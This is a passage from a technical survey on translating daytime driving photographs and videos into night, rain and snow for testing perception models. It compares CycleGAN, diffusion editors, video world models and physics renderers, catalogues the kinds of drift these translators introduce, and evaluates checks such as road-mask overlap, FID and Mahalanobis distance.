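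AutoAWG achieves an FID of 12.5 and an FVD, the equivalent for video, of 79.4, or 6.3 and 51.7 when it also receives the first frame. Hu and colleagues left the weather unchanged when measuring these scores, to compare AutoAWG fairly with other video generators, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it generates night or snow. A detector's mAP is more relevant. It fell only from 0.355 to 0.338 after translation into normal, rainy and night conditions, compared with a fall to 0.182 with the rival MagicDrive-V2. A small drop is desirable in training data, but in a test it could also mean that the translated night scenes are too easy.

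### Rewarding the translator for leaving objects alone

Ning and colleagues wanted RealWeather to learn from real bad weather, although nobody has the same video in sunshine. They solved this by pairing each real video with a generated version in the opposite weather, in three stages:

1. FLUX.2-dev clears the weather from the first frame of a real rain, snow or fog video, and the video model Cosmos-Transfer2.5 extends the clear look to the other frames. RealWeather learns from 4,000 such pairs to turn the artificial clear video into the real one.
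2. The trained model adds bad weather to 1,000 real clear videos, after an editor has given them the same artificial look. RealWeather uses these pairs to learn the reverse direction.
3. The reverse model makes more natural clear versions of another 3,000 real bad-weather videos, and RealWeather learns the forward direction again from those.

The target is a real video at every stage, so the artificial flaws are always in the input. The third stage matters because the first clear videos lack sun glare and motion blur. Without this stage, the model sometimes treated glare in real footage as weather and drew unnatural rain or snow there.

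Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several videos and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score uses SAM3 to find lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the source video x and the output x̂:

R = Σₖ wₖ IoU(Mₖ(x), Mₖ(x̂)),

where Mₖ marks the pixels of class k and wₖ is its weight. If a car moves or vanishes, the overlap and the reward fall. The average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69 after this training.

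Ning and colleagues compute the reward without the text prompt, when the model tends to leave the weather unchanged. If they computed it on snowy output, the model would lose reward for correctly covering a lane marking with snow. This choice protects realism, but the reward doesn't directly measure whether pedestrians remain in the image when the weather changes to snow. That depends on the model's training in unchanged weather carrying over to snow.

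In a comparison on 100 clear videos, a vision-language model rated RealWeather's weather the most realistic, but its structure distance of 0.04 was slightly worse than AutoAWG's 0.03. A general video editor had the lowest distance, 0.01, but often added too little weather. RealWeather was trained on rain, snow and fog. It can also produce night scenes, but Ning and colleagues show only examples of these. The tester controls it through text and can't specify where snow should settle.

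It is also slow, at 2.5 frames a second on eight Nvidia B200 processors. An hour of video at 25 frames a second would take ten hours.

### Newer driving world models

RealWeather starts from a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will continue. *MeteoVerse*, one of two other world models that appeared in autumn 2026, generates a future video from one image, a camera path and a weather instruction. It can keep, add or remove weather at a chosen intensity. Since the later frames never existed as photographs, they have no human labels to reuse. MeteoVerse is therefore better suited to inventing new scenes than to translating a labelled test set.

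HorizonComposer edits existing videos, for example by changing them to night. Its training pairs come partly from repeated drives along the same route, where the traffic differs, and partly from artificial edits, which may contain invented objects. Soroco and colleagues mark each pixel of each pair as reliable or unreliable, and the model learns the difference. The trained model then runs with every pixel marked reliable. Marking individual pixels is more precise than discarding whole pairs, which matters because nearly every video has some fault.

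HorizonComposer takes the overall look from an edited first frame, which may not match the moving traffic. To avoid a jolt at the start, it generates two extra frames before the video, guided by the opening frames in reverse order, and then deletes them. The lane markings in its output overlapped with the originals 20% more than those from the pipeline that made its artificial pairs, but only 7% more on a dataset it was not trained on.

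### Calculating rain, fog and lamplight

A renderer doesn't have to learn what rain does to light. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculate the share of an object's light that reaches the camera as

L = exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d),

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d is the distance in kilometres. A car 100 metres away keeps 91% of its light at 5 mm an hour and 51% at 100 mm. The renderer adds scattered daylight to replace part of what is lost, which gives distant objects a foggy look. It then simulates the larger drops one by one and draws each as a streak, coloured by the light around it.

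A rain renderer lets the tester set the rainfall as a number without moving any buildings or pedestrians. However, it needs the distance of every pixel, the camera's calibration and exposure time, and the speed of the car. It also leaves the road dry. Tremblay and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN on clear and rainy photographs, which made the roads convincingly wet. But the GAN also added the reflection of a pole that wasn't there, blurred the whole picture because its rainy training photographs had drops on the lens, and gave no control over the amount of rain. In a combined version, the GAN wets the scene and the renderer adds a measured amount of rain, though people found these images less realistic than those from the GAN alone.

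To render a realistic night scene, a program needs the positions of the lamps. *AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distance, orientation, colour and roughness of every visible surface in a driving video, using laser measurements or the camera's known height to convert the distances to metres. It then treats each street lamp and headlight as a 3D spotlight and calculates how much light reaches each surface. A lit lamp therefore brightens the pavement beneath it, a link that a discriminator judging small patches can miss. The tester can switch individual lamps on and off, which fits the van's two severities, one with street lamps and one with headlights only. Similar calculations thicken fog with distance and put snow on surfaces that face upwards.

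The result depends on the estimates. When Liu and colleagues used distances rounded to whole steps, the lamplight fell on the road in jagged bands. The program can't detect a lamp outside the frame, so its light is missing unless the tester adds it. Where no lamplight reaches, AutoWeather4D tints the picture to keep it minimally visible, so a pedestrian who would be invisible on a real unlit road may still be faintly visible. Finally, a small diffusion model makes the video look like real camera footage. In tests on 120 videos, vehicle boxes in the output overlapped the true ones by 0.915, nearly the same as the 0.913 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5.

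### Copying a diffusion model into a CycleGAN

Speed hardly matters for the van's 5,000 photographs, because even the slowest of Baresi and colleagues' three editors, at 2.2 seconds an image, would finish in about three hours. It becomes important when a driving network steers a simulated car, because each image depends on the previous steering command, so nobody can translate the images in advance.

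Baresi and colleagues sped up translation with knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. For each condition, they used a diffusion model to edit simulator images, then trained a CycleGAN on 2,000 pairs of original and edited images. This took about four hours of GPU time per network and required no photographs of the condition. The CycleGAN then translated an image in 12 milliseconds, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 seconds for the diffusion models. In the Udacity simulator, a run of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes without translation, 16.0 minutes with the CycleGAN (about 2% longer), and between 53 and 77 minutes with the diffusion models. In the more detailed CARLA simulator, with three larger camera views, the CycleGAN added 20% to the running time, while the slowest diffusion method lengthened a 17-minute run to nearly eight hours.

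Distilling the diffusion model into a CycleGAN also makes the images more consistent from frame to frame. The diffusion model draws new noise for every frame, while the CycleGAN has learned one typical version of the condition and gives similar frames a similar look. With the CycleGAN, a tester can also replay a failure and get the same images.

A CycleGAN trained to copy a diffusion model reproduces that model's rendering of the condition, including any mistakes. Baresi and colleagues kept the saved version of each CycleGAN whose images had the lowest FID against the diffusion model's output. If the diffusion model drew night as a blue tint, a CycleGAN that did the same would get an excellent score. The tester also can't use a text prompt or guidance settings with the CycleGAN, and needs another network for every new condition.

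For still photographs, CycleGAN-Turbo is a sensible first choice if the van's developer has unlabelled night images. AutoWeather4D is better suited to comparing lit and unlit streets if video is available. A plain or distilled CycleGAN is the practical option inside a running simulator. The speeds in the table were measured on different processors and at different image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

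| Method | Data needed | Speed | Control | Scene preservation | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired photographs of both conditions | 0.02 s per image | None after training | Keeps most shapes; may erase or swap objects | Repeatable, but treats frames separately |
| InstructPix2Pix | None | 0.9 to 11 s per image | Text and two guidance settings | Often distorts the road | Poor |
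| Inpainting | A mask for each image | 1.2 s per image | Text and mask | Exact inside the mask, none outside | Steady inside the mask only |
| Inpainting with ControlNet | A mask and edge map for each image | 2.2 s per image | Text, noise level and edge weight | Good, but the road may drift | Poor |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | Unpaired photographs of both conditions | 0.3 s per image | Caption, but no strength setting | Slightly better than CycleGAN | Treats frames separately |
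| General image editors | None | Usually seconds per image | Detailed text | May move or invent objects | Poor |
| AutoAWG | Bad-weather stills and ordinary driving videos | Offline only | Type of weather | Strong for masked objects | Good over hundreds of frames |
| RealWeather | 8,000 unpaired videos | 2.5 frames per second on eight B200s | Text, including intensity | Good, through the overlap reward | Good |
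| Physics-based rain | Distances, camera calibration and car speed | Offline only | Rainfall in mm per hour | Exact, apart from what the rain hides | Drops follow the car's motion |
| AutoWeather4D | Video, plus laser data or camera height | About 5 minutes per short night video | Individual lamps, fog density | Good | Good |
| Distilled CycleGAN | 2,000 diffusion-made pairs per condition | 0.01 s per image | None after training | Inherits the teacher's errors | Better than its teacher |

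## How translated images differ from real night and snow

Drift is any difference between translated images and real images of the target condition that could change a test result. A pedestrian missing from the translated image matters to a pedestrian detector, while a slightly wrong shade of sky may not. Some drift lowers a score and some raises it, and a tester can't assume the effects cancel out.

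| Kind of drift | Cause | Visible sign | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted objects | The target photographs contain fewer of them | Bare road where the source shows a person | Too low |
| Invented objects | The target photographs contain more of them, or more lights like theirs | A tail light with no car | Too low, if the detector reports them |
| Hidden signal | The cycle loss rewards a recoverable copy of the source | Fine texture in flat areas, visible only at high contrast | Unknown |
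| Missing physics | The translator has no model of lamps, surfaces or the camera | Dark headlamps, a glow without a lamp, no noise or blur | Either way |
| Narrow range | Training photographs rarely show extreme conditions | Every night looks alike | Usually too high |
| Content mismatch | The translator keeps the daytime traffic | Rush hour under a black sky | Precision too high for objects that are rarer at night |
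| Flicker | The translator processes each frame separately | Lamps and windows that blink | Too low for models that compare frames |

### Why a perfect match erases people

The adversarial loss is smallest when the translated images, as a set, have the same distribution as real photographs of the target condition, including what the photographs show. Suppose 10% of the van's day images contain a pedestrian, but only 2% of its night images do. Of 1,000 day images, 100 would contain a pedestrian, but a translated set that matched real night perfectly would have only 20 such images. The translator would therefore have to erase the pedestrians from at least 80 of the 100. If each of those 100 images had one pedestrian and the tester kept the original labels, a detector that found every remaining pedestrian would have a recall of 20%.

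If the target photographs contain more of something than the source images, the translator has to add it to match them perfectly. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* shows this with street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto, which have more sky and fewer trees than Cityscapes. Translators trained on the two sets turned some of the sky into vegetation. The paper also criticises FID and similar measures because they give better scores when two sets of images match, even if their contents ought to differ. A good FID therefore doesn't show that pedestrians in the original images are still there after translation.

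In practice, the match is never perfect, partly because the cycle loss discourages deletions. Cohen, Luck and Honari (*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, 2018) tested how much the mix of training images matters. Their translation models turned one type of MRI brain scan into another that shows the same tissue with different contrast. They used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic collection, half with a tumour and half without, and kept 300 for testing.

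Cohen and colleagues trained CycleGAN on source scans that were always half healthy, and varied the share of target scans with tumours across eleven values from 0% to 100%. They also trained a conditional GAN and a network with only an L1 loss at each value, which made 33 models in all. Those last two types need matched pairs, so the share of scans with tumours changed in both the source and target sets. A separate classifier, which was correct on 80% of the test scans, then labelled each translated scan as showing a tumour or not.

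With CycleGAN, the share of translated scans with tumours rose as the target set contained more tumours, whereas an unbiased translator would have kept that share constant. The version trained on healthy targets removed tumours from scans that had them, and the version trained only on tumours added them to healthy brains. The classifier's errors make the size of the effect uncertain, but they can hardly explain the trend, since the same classifier judged translations of the same 300 scans each time.

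The conditional GAN gave steadier diagnoses, though its pixel error still varied with the training mix. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a later review of cancer imaging, concludes that the GAN probably invented some features too. The L1 network was the least biased and clearly failed only when it had to translate tumours without having trained on any. Matched pairs therefore reduce the problem but do not remove it. A few thousand night photographs could easily include no wheelchair users, just as the target set in that test included no tumours.

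### Invented lamps

Bright red, green and white spots are among the clearest signs that a photograph was taken at night, so a generator can get the discriminator to classify its images as real by adding some. In *Bridging Day and Night*, Li, Tan and Tan (2026) found false tail lights and traffic signals in the output of existing translators. To measure how much these harm detection, they trained detectors on real day images and translated night images, then tested them on 3,929 real night photographs from BDD100K.

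A detector trained on day images alone had an average precision of 8.3 for traffic lights. Adding translated images lowered this figure with all ten earlier translators tested, including to 5.4 with CUT, 4.6 with CycleGAN and 3.5 with InstructPix2Pix. The mean over all classes can obscure this drop. With CUT, it rose slightly, from 13.8 to 14.1, while the traffic-light score fell by about a third.

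Three of the ten translators use the labelled boxes to protect objects during training. They did no better on traffic lights, with scores between 4.4 and 6.3, because they protect only what is inside the boxes and the false lamps appear outside them. Li and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator a second output, which estimates the class of every pixel. Their loss penalises any background pixel that looks like a labelled class:

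L = (1/|B|) Σ_{i∈B} Σ_c p_c(i)²,

where B is the set of background pixels and p_c(i) is the estimated probability that pixel i belongs to class c. Another loss pushes the features of such pixels away from the average features of real cars, signals and other labelled objects.

With both losses, the traffic-light score was 8.6, compared with 5.5 without them and 11.9 for a detector trained on real night images. The translated images no longer did harm, but for this class they were barely better than no night images. The method also depends on complete labels. If the annotators missed a pedestrian in a day image, the loss penalises keeping that person in the translated image, as it would an invented object.

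### A copy of the day hidden in the night

Zhu and colleagues' maps suggested that CycleGAN can satisfy the cycle loss by hiding details in its output. For *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the second generator restored the dots exactly when it turned the map back into a photograph. When Chu and colleagues strongly raised the map's local contrast, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked empty.

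They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, with neighbouring pixels changing together, had little effect. Most of the information used to rebuild the photographs was therefore in faint differences between adjacent pixels rather than in the visible map.

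In another experiment, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field in the photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how the generated map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the second generator rebuilt the photograph with both trees. They could also make the second generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice by invisibly adjusting almost any map. Such an adjustment is an adversarial perturbation, and they argue that the cycle loss trains one generator to produce these perturbations and the other to respond to them.

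Cycle loss also rewards a day-to-night translator for hiding information, so a low loss doesn't prove that a pedestrian is still visible in the night image.

The detector under test also receives the hidden pattern. The pattern might disturb the detector as noise does, or preserve faint edges of a person whom real darkness would have hidden. Chu and colleagues studied only CycleGAN's own generators, so the effect on an unrelated detector is unknown. Saving the translated images as JPEGs would probably weaken the pattern, but real test photographs would then need the same compression.

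### Lamps, cameras and snow

A daytime photograph contains little evidence of which lamps will be on at night. In *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024), Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues compared several translators by eye on ACDC images. CycleGAN left some daylight in the scene, made the night sky light blue and added red glows in inconsistent places. Vehicle lamps and traffic lights stayed off, and any lamps that were lit did not appear to illuminate their surroundings. ControlNet produced a more realistic sky, but it also left traffic lights and street lamps off, and it gave the pictures a violet tint.

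Leftover daylight raises the score by making pedestrians easier to find, while unlit headlamps can lower it by making cars harder to find. Lamps are often the most visible part of a car at night, and a detector trained on real night images may rely on them.

The camera also needs a longer exposure in the dark, which blurs anything that moves, and it amplifies a weak signal, which adds noise. If the exposure lengthens from 1/1000 to 1/30 of a second, the van, at 50 km/h, moves 46 cm during the exposure instead of 1.4 cm. The translator starts from the sharp daytime picture and would have to invent the blur without knowing the speed of anything in it. Training on shrunken images removes most of the noise, because reducing a photograph from 1,920 to 256 pixels across averages about 56 pixels into one.

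Tzevelekakis and colleagues built a renderer, SOLO, that estimates the shape of the scene, finds lamps of 16 types, switches some of them on at random and calculates where the light falls. It then adds sensor noise and glare around the lamps. When they used the images to adapt a segmenter to night, leaving out the noise and glare lowered its mIoU from 55.1 to 53.6. Choosing realistically which lamps to light made no clear difference compared with lighting all of them, perhaps because lighting them all made objects easier to see.

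SOLO leaves out shiny reflections because its estimates of surface roughness were too poor to use. *NPSim* (2025), a thesis that also renders night from a single daytime image, leaves the blur of moving objects to future work.

Snow settles on every exposed surface that faces upwards, so a picture with white trees and bare roofs is usually wrong. A discriminator that scores small patches may still classify it as real. *TPSeNCE* (2023) compared snow translators and found that CUT added too little snow, and that another model's snowy roads had hardly any reflections.

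Deep snow also changes the shape of a scene by burying kerbs and forming banks. Ning and colleagues point out that a depth or edge map from the clear image doesn't contain these new shapes. A translator that follows such a map closely will keep the cars in place but will tend to keep the snow thin.

### One typical night

A translator learns mostly from common conditions. *TPSeNCE* trained its translator on pictures of mostly mild rain with weak lamps, and the output can't represent extremely heavy rain. A detector is most likely to fail in the conditions that are missing. Suppose the van's detector finds 90% of pedestrians on ordinary nights but only 50% on the worst tenth of nights, for a true average of 86%. A test set of ordinary nights gives 90%, which is only four points too high, but it leaves out the nights on which the detector misses half the pedestrians.

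Image editors that follow written instructions can leave out mild cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether real ACDC photographs convincingly showed their labelled condition. The models accepted only 93% of the rain images and 92% of the snow images, possibly because light rain and thin snow are hard to see. Ruck and colleagues warn that generated weather may be more pronounced than real weather. Testing on such images could therefore underestimate how well a model performs on an average wet day.

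### Daytime traffic after dark

A translator that preserves every object also preserves the daytime traffic, so its images can't match the number of pedestrians in real night photographs.

Keeping all the pedestrians is still better for a test because recall doesn't depend on how common they are, although precision does. Suppose the detector finds 80% of pedestrians and gives 20 false alarms per 1,000 images. With daytime traffic, those images contain 100 pedestrians, so it finds 80 and its precision is 80 out of 100, or 80%. With real night traffic, they contain only 20 pedestrians, so it finds 16 and its precision falls to 16 out of 36, or 44%. The detector is no worse at night, but a driver would experience far more unnecessary braking per real pedestrian.

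### Flicker between frames

Translation can turn small differences between successive video frames into large ones. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) reports flicker in most of its test videos when CycleGAN processed them frame by frame. *Learning Temporally and Semantically Consistent Unpaired Video-to-video Translation Through Pseudo-Supervision* (2022) notes that flicker can occur even if every frame looks well translated on its own. *Preserving Semantic and Temporal Consistency for Unpaired Video-to-Video Translation* (2019) also found that earlier methods changed the class of some regions from one frame to the next.

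Flicker matters less for a detector that processes single images than for a steering network such as Rambo, which compares frames. The 2022 paper reduces flicker without measuring real motion. It shifts the pixels of a still frame by an invented motion to create the next frame, and shifts the translated frame in the same way. It then trains the translator to make its translation of the new frame consistent with the shifted translation.

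### Holding objects in place

*AugGAN* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) trains a CycleGAN-like translator to label every pixel of the source image as well as translate it. An encoder computes features of the source image, which the generator uses to draw the night image and a parsing network uses to predict the labels. A segmentation loss compares the predicted labels with the correct ones. The generator and the parsing network share most of their weights, so the generator has to work with features that distinguish a car from the road behind it.

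The way AugGAN's translation and segmentation networks share weights strongly affected the results. Huang and colleagues translated day scenes from the simulator SYNTHIA, trained the detector Faster R-CNN on the results and tested it on SYNTHIA's own night scenes. The detector's average precision for vehicles was 39.9 when the two networks shared only the encoder, 57.2 when they shared all their weights, and 68.7 when their early layers were identical and a loss kept the later ones similar. CycleGAN, which has no segmentation network, scored 65.9, so the first two ways of sharing weights were worse than leaving segmentation out. Adding segmentation to the night-to-day translation as well raised AugGAN's score to 72.2.

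Results on real photographs were mixed. The table shows the average precision of the same detector on 9,366 real night images, after training on translated day images from two collections. All three translators had learned what night looks like from the video game Grand Theft Auto.

| Source images | CycleGAN | UNIT | AugGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, a public collection of German streets | 72.0 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
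| Daytime drives in scenes similar to the night test | 86.2 | 85.9 | 86.1 |

AugGAN helped the detector a great deal when the source images came from elsewhere, but not at all when they resembled the test images. These scores are indirect evidence that AugGAN preserves the scene, since a detector can also benefit from more realistic light.

*GAN-Based Day-to-Night Image Style Transfer for Nighttime Vehicle Detection* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes an extended version that also segments the translated image and compares the result with the source's labels. In a survey of 47 people, it received higher ratings for preserving objects than CycleGAN and UNIT. It still produces only one night image per source image. It also needs pixel labels for both conditions, so the researchers trained it on simulated streets. They note that the night scenes in SYNTHIA are not really dark.

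The successor, Multimodal AugGAN, produces many nights from one source. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Structure-Consistent Image-to-Image Translation*, replaced the pixel-by-pixel cycle loss with a comparison of labels. Let G translate day into night using a random vector z, let F translate back, and let m be the correct labels of the source image x. With a parsing network P for each condition and the cross-entropy CE as a measure of wrong labels, the structure losses for this direction are

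CE(P_night(G(x, z)), m) + CE(P_day(F(G(x, z))), m).

The rebuilt day image needs the same objects in the same places, but its colours can differ, so the generator has less information to hide in the night image. It could still hide some in principle, because the parsing networks train together with the generators and could learn to decode a faint pattern, as CycleGAN's second generator did.

In a survey of 74 people, Multimodal AugGAN scored 3.31 out of 5 for realism, variety and object preservation combined, compared with 1.63 for MUNIT. Detectors trained on its images had an average precision of 67.0 on real night images from BDD100K, compared with 64.4 for AugGAN and 59.9 for MUNIT. The largest vehicle in each image varied more between the generated night versions, scoring 0.155 on a measure of perceived difference, compared with 0.108 for MUNIT.

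Lin and colleagues count nearly black vehicles in the rival models' images as a fault, because a detector can't learn from a car that isn't visible. But they acknowledge in the article on the extended AugGAN that a dark car on an unlit road may be almost invisible in reality too. The structure losses penalise such an image because the parsing network can't find the car, so a test set made with these losses may be too easy.

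### What newer generators have fixed

The general image editors of 2025 mostly produce convincing weather. Ruck and colleagues used four of them to add fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear ACDC photographs, then used three vision-language models to check each result for realism and scene preservation. The pass rate was 95% for Qwen's editor, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 86% for GPT-Image-1 and 63% for Flux Kontext, compared with 26% for the better of two filter libraries. For night, Qwen and Gemini both reached 96%, but Flux reached only 18%, mainly because it darkened scenes so much that their content disappeared.

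Almost all rejections of the better filter library's images were for lack of realism alone, whereas 74% of GPT-Image-1's rejections and 67% of Qwen's were only for changes to the scene. These scene-change rejections were roughly 10% of all judgements on GPT-Image-1's images and 3 to 4% on Qwen's. Scene changes are harder to notice than a badly drawn night, and they make the original images' labels wrong.

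Video models also add effects that earlier translators lacked. Ning and colleagues' RealWeather generates spray from tyres, moving windscreen wipers, reflections on wet roads and settled snow, but they warn that the model may invent objects without their overlap reward. For day-to-night translation, *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* warns that pedestrians can still be distorted, displaced or missing in images that otherwise resemble night.

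*SparseWAM* (2026), a November paper on driving models, used the editor FLUX.2-klein to make 400 night images and 400 rain images, with instructions to keep the layout and all objects unchanged. Because such edits "can fail silently", two people inspected every image for changes to the road, the traffic and the camera's viewpoint.

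## Checking images before they enter the test

Two people could inspect every image in the SparseWAM study because there were only 800. The delivery van example has 5,000 daytime photographs and two severities of night, which makes 10,000 translated images. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 56 hours to compare them all with their sources. Automatic checks can do most of this work, but each misses certain faults. The tester first checks individual images, then compares the whole set with real night photographs, and then has people inspect a sample.

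### Comparing road masks

The first check is whether the translation preserved the scene. Baresi and colleagues used a score called OC-TSS (One Class Targeted Semantic Segmentation). A segmenter marks every road pixel in the source image and in the translated image, and the score measures how well the two masks agree, from 0 to 1. If agreement is measured as intersection over union (IoU), for example, a translator that widened a road from 20,000 pixels to 23,000 would score 20,000/23,000 = 0.87.

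Baresi and colleagues rejected every image that scored below 0.9. To choose this threshold, they sorted 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared the scores within each group with the scores between groups. They then looked at samples of the images that a threshold would keep or discard. They chose a strict value because they preferred losing valid images to admitting invalid ones. The threshold suits one simulator with 320-pixel-wide images, so a tester with another camera should repeat this process.

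They also compared the check with human judgement. Participants saw 108 pairs of source and translated images and decided whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way in both. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People judged the road the same | People judged it different |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the check | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected by the check | 16 | 20 |

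Baresi and colleagues report that the check wrongly accepted 3% of the images, but they calculated this by dividing the three errors by all 87 images. The check accepted 13% of the 23 images that people judged invalid. Of the 51 images it accepted, 6% were invalid. This last figure is more useful to a tester because only accepted images enter the test, though with so few images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. The check also rejected a quarter of the valid images.

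The 13% figure depends on the researchers' decision to take half the pairs from images the check had accepted and half from those it had rejected. In ordinary use, the check rejected only 12% of the images made by inpainting with a second pass. If 6% of accepted images and 56% of rejected ones are invalid there too, 100 such images include about 12 invalid ones, and the check accepts about five of them. It would then miss over 40% of the invalid images, even though only 6% of the images it accepted would still be invalid.

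Of the 21 pairs on which people reached no consensus, the check had accepted three and rejected 18. Those 18 were a third of all its rejections.

A road mask contains no information about pedestrians, so a translator could erase everyone on the pavement and still score 1. The participants would also have called the image valid, since they were asked only about the road. The score does not measure realism either. In a second survey, people rated the instruction-edited images that had passed the check as less realistic than those from the two inpainting methods.

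### Checking each pedestrian

For tests in city traffic, Baresi and colleagues applied the same threshold separately to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. This is better than using a road mask alone, but the check can still miss the loss of a small object because one mask covers a whole class. If the translator preserves a nearby pedestrian of 10,800 pixels but erases a distant one of 300, the IoU of the pedestrian masks before and after translation is 10,800/11,100 = 0.97, and the image passes. The van's tester should check each labelled pedestrian individually, by looking for a person inside the original box.

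The segmenter that checks the images must work at night. A network like HRNet, which did very badly on ACDC's night images, would reject many faithful images because it couldn't find what they contained. The segmenter should also be a different network from the model under test. If the van's own detector were used to check which pedestrians were still present after translation, the check would remove the images on which the detector failed, and its recall on the rest would be nearly perfect.

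### Which scores follow the behaviour of a driving model

A high quality score is useful only if the model under test behaves on the image as it would on a real photograph. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, which introduced OC-TSS, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) examined this for simulator images translated to look real. For the detector YOLOv3, they had 1,064 matched pairs of simulated and real street scenes. For the steering network DAVE-2, they had 197 pairs, aligned by hand, from a small model car on an indoor track. They trained pix2pix and CycleGAN, saved each at three stages of training, and measured how much each driving model's errors on the translated images differed from its errors on the real ones.

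Scores that compare pixels were unreliable. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, for example, is high when a translated image is close to its real counterpart, so it should correlate negatively with the error. It did for steering on CycleGAN's images, at −0.33 to −0.45. For vehicle detection on pix2pix's images, the correlation was positive, at 0.30 to 0.35, so images closer to the real photograph tended to produce larger errors.

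OC-TSS was the only score with a stable relationship to prediction error on both tasks. Lambertenghi and Stocco's version measures the difference between the masks, so it should correlate positively with error. The correlation was 0.15 to 0.57 for detection, using the vehicle class, and 0.31 to 0.44 for steering, using the road. Comparing all classes together gave only −0.09 to 0.26 for detection, so it helps to choose the class that matters to the model under test. Even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors. For detection, OC-TSS also correlated in the wrong direction with a measure of whether the network was using the relevant part of the image.

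The study included no translation to night or snow, so its correlations may not apply to the van, though the general warning probably does. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 combined different kinds of measures, such as sensor realism and driving behaviour. They stress that making simulated input more realistic does not establish that a simulated test and a real one would produce the same verdict.

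### Fréchet Inception Distance

Once single images have passed, the tester can compare the whole set with real photographs of the target condition. The usual measure is Fréchet Inception Distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. A program passes each image through the classifier Inception-v3 and records 2,048 features from one of its last layers. For each set, it computes the mean of the features and their covariance, which describes how they vary together. If m and C are the mean and covariance of the translated images, and m_w and C_w those of the real ones, then

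FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

A set of translated images can get a good FID even if some of them are bad, because FID uses only means and covariances. Suppose half of the real night photographs have a value of 4 for some feature and half have a value of 6, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1. Of 100 translated images, 96 have a value of 5, two have 0 and two have 10. Their mean and standard deviation are also 5 and 1, so FID is zero, although four of the images are far from every real photograph. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in two dimensions, where two different pentagons of points get a perfect score.

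FID can also miss rare faults. Heusel and colleagues showed that it rises steadily as noise, blur or black rectangles damage a set of face photographs, or as unrelated pictures replace some of the faces, but the smallest share they replaced was 25%. If a translator erases a pedestrian from 2% of the van's images, the means and covariances that FID compares barely change.

FID also depends on the number of images. Vashist and colleagues compared random samples of ImageNet photographs with the full collection of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000, although every image was real. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial case in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. A tester who relies on ACDC has only about a thousand real night images. FID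 also varies strongly with how the images are prepared, according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), so the tester has to resize and compress both sets in the same way.

A tester can't tell whether an FID of 70 is good or bad without a baseline. For the van, the most useful baseline is the FID between two sets of real night photographs from its own camera, each the same size as the translated sample. Xia and colleagues used this kind of baseline for their sunny drives.

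Vashist and colleagues propose a measure that also works for single images, the distance from each generated image to the most similar real one. The tester can sort the translated images by this distance and first inspect those farthest from any real image. This should find green skies and distorted cars, but probably not an erased pedestrian, because the resulting empty night street resembles real images of empty night streets.

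### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the mean of a reference set, in standard deviations and with allowance for features that vary together. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that features common to all images could swamp the few that distinguish one group from another. Their remedy is to subtract the distance to a background distribution fitted to all the groups together. They worked with squared distances, whereas Ruck and colleagues take the square root:

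d_k(x) = √[(x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k)],

d_rel(x) = d_k(x) − d_0(x).

Here x is the feature vector of a translated image, μ_k and Σ_k are the mean and covariance of the feature vectors of real photographs of condition k, and d_0 is the same kind of distance to real photographs of all the adverse conditions combined. A lower d_rel means the image is closer to the target condition.

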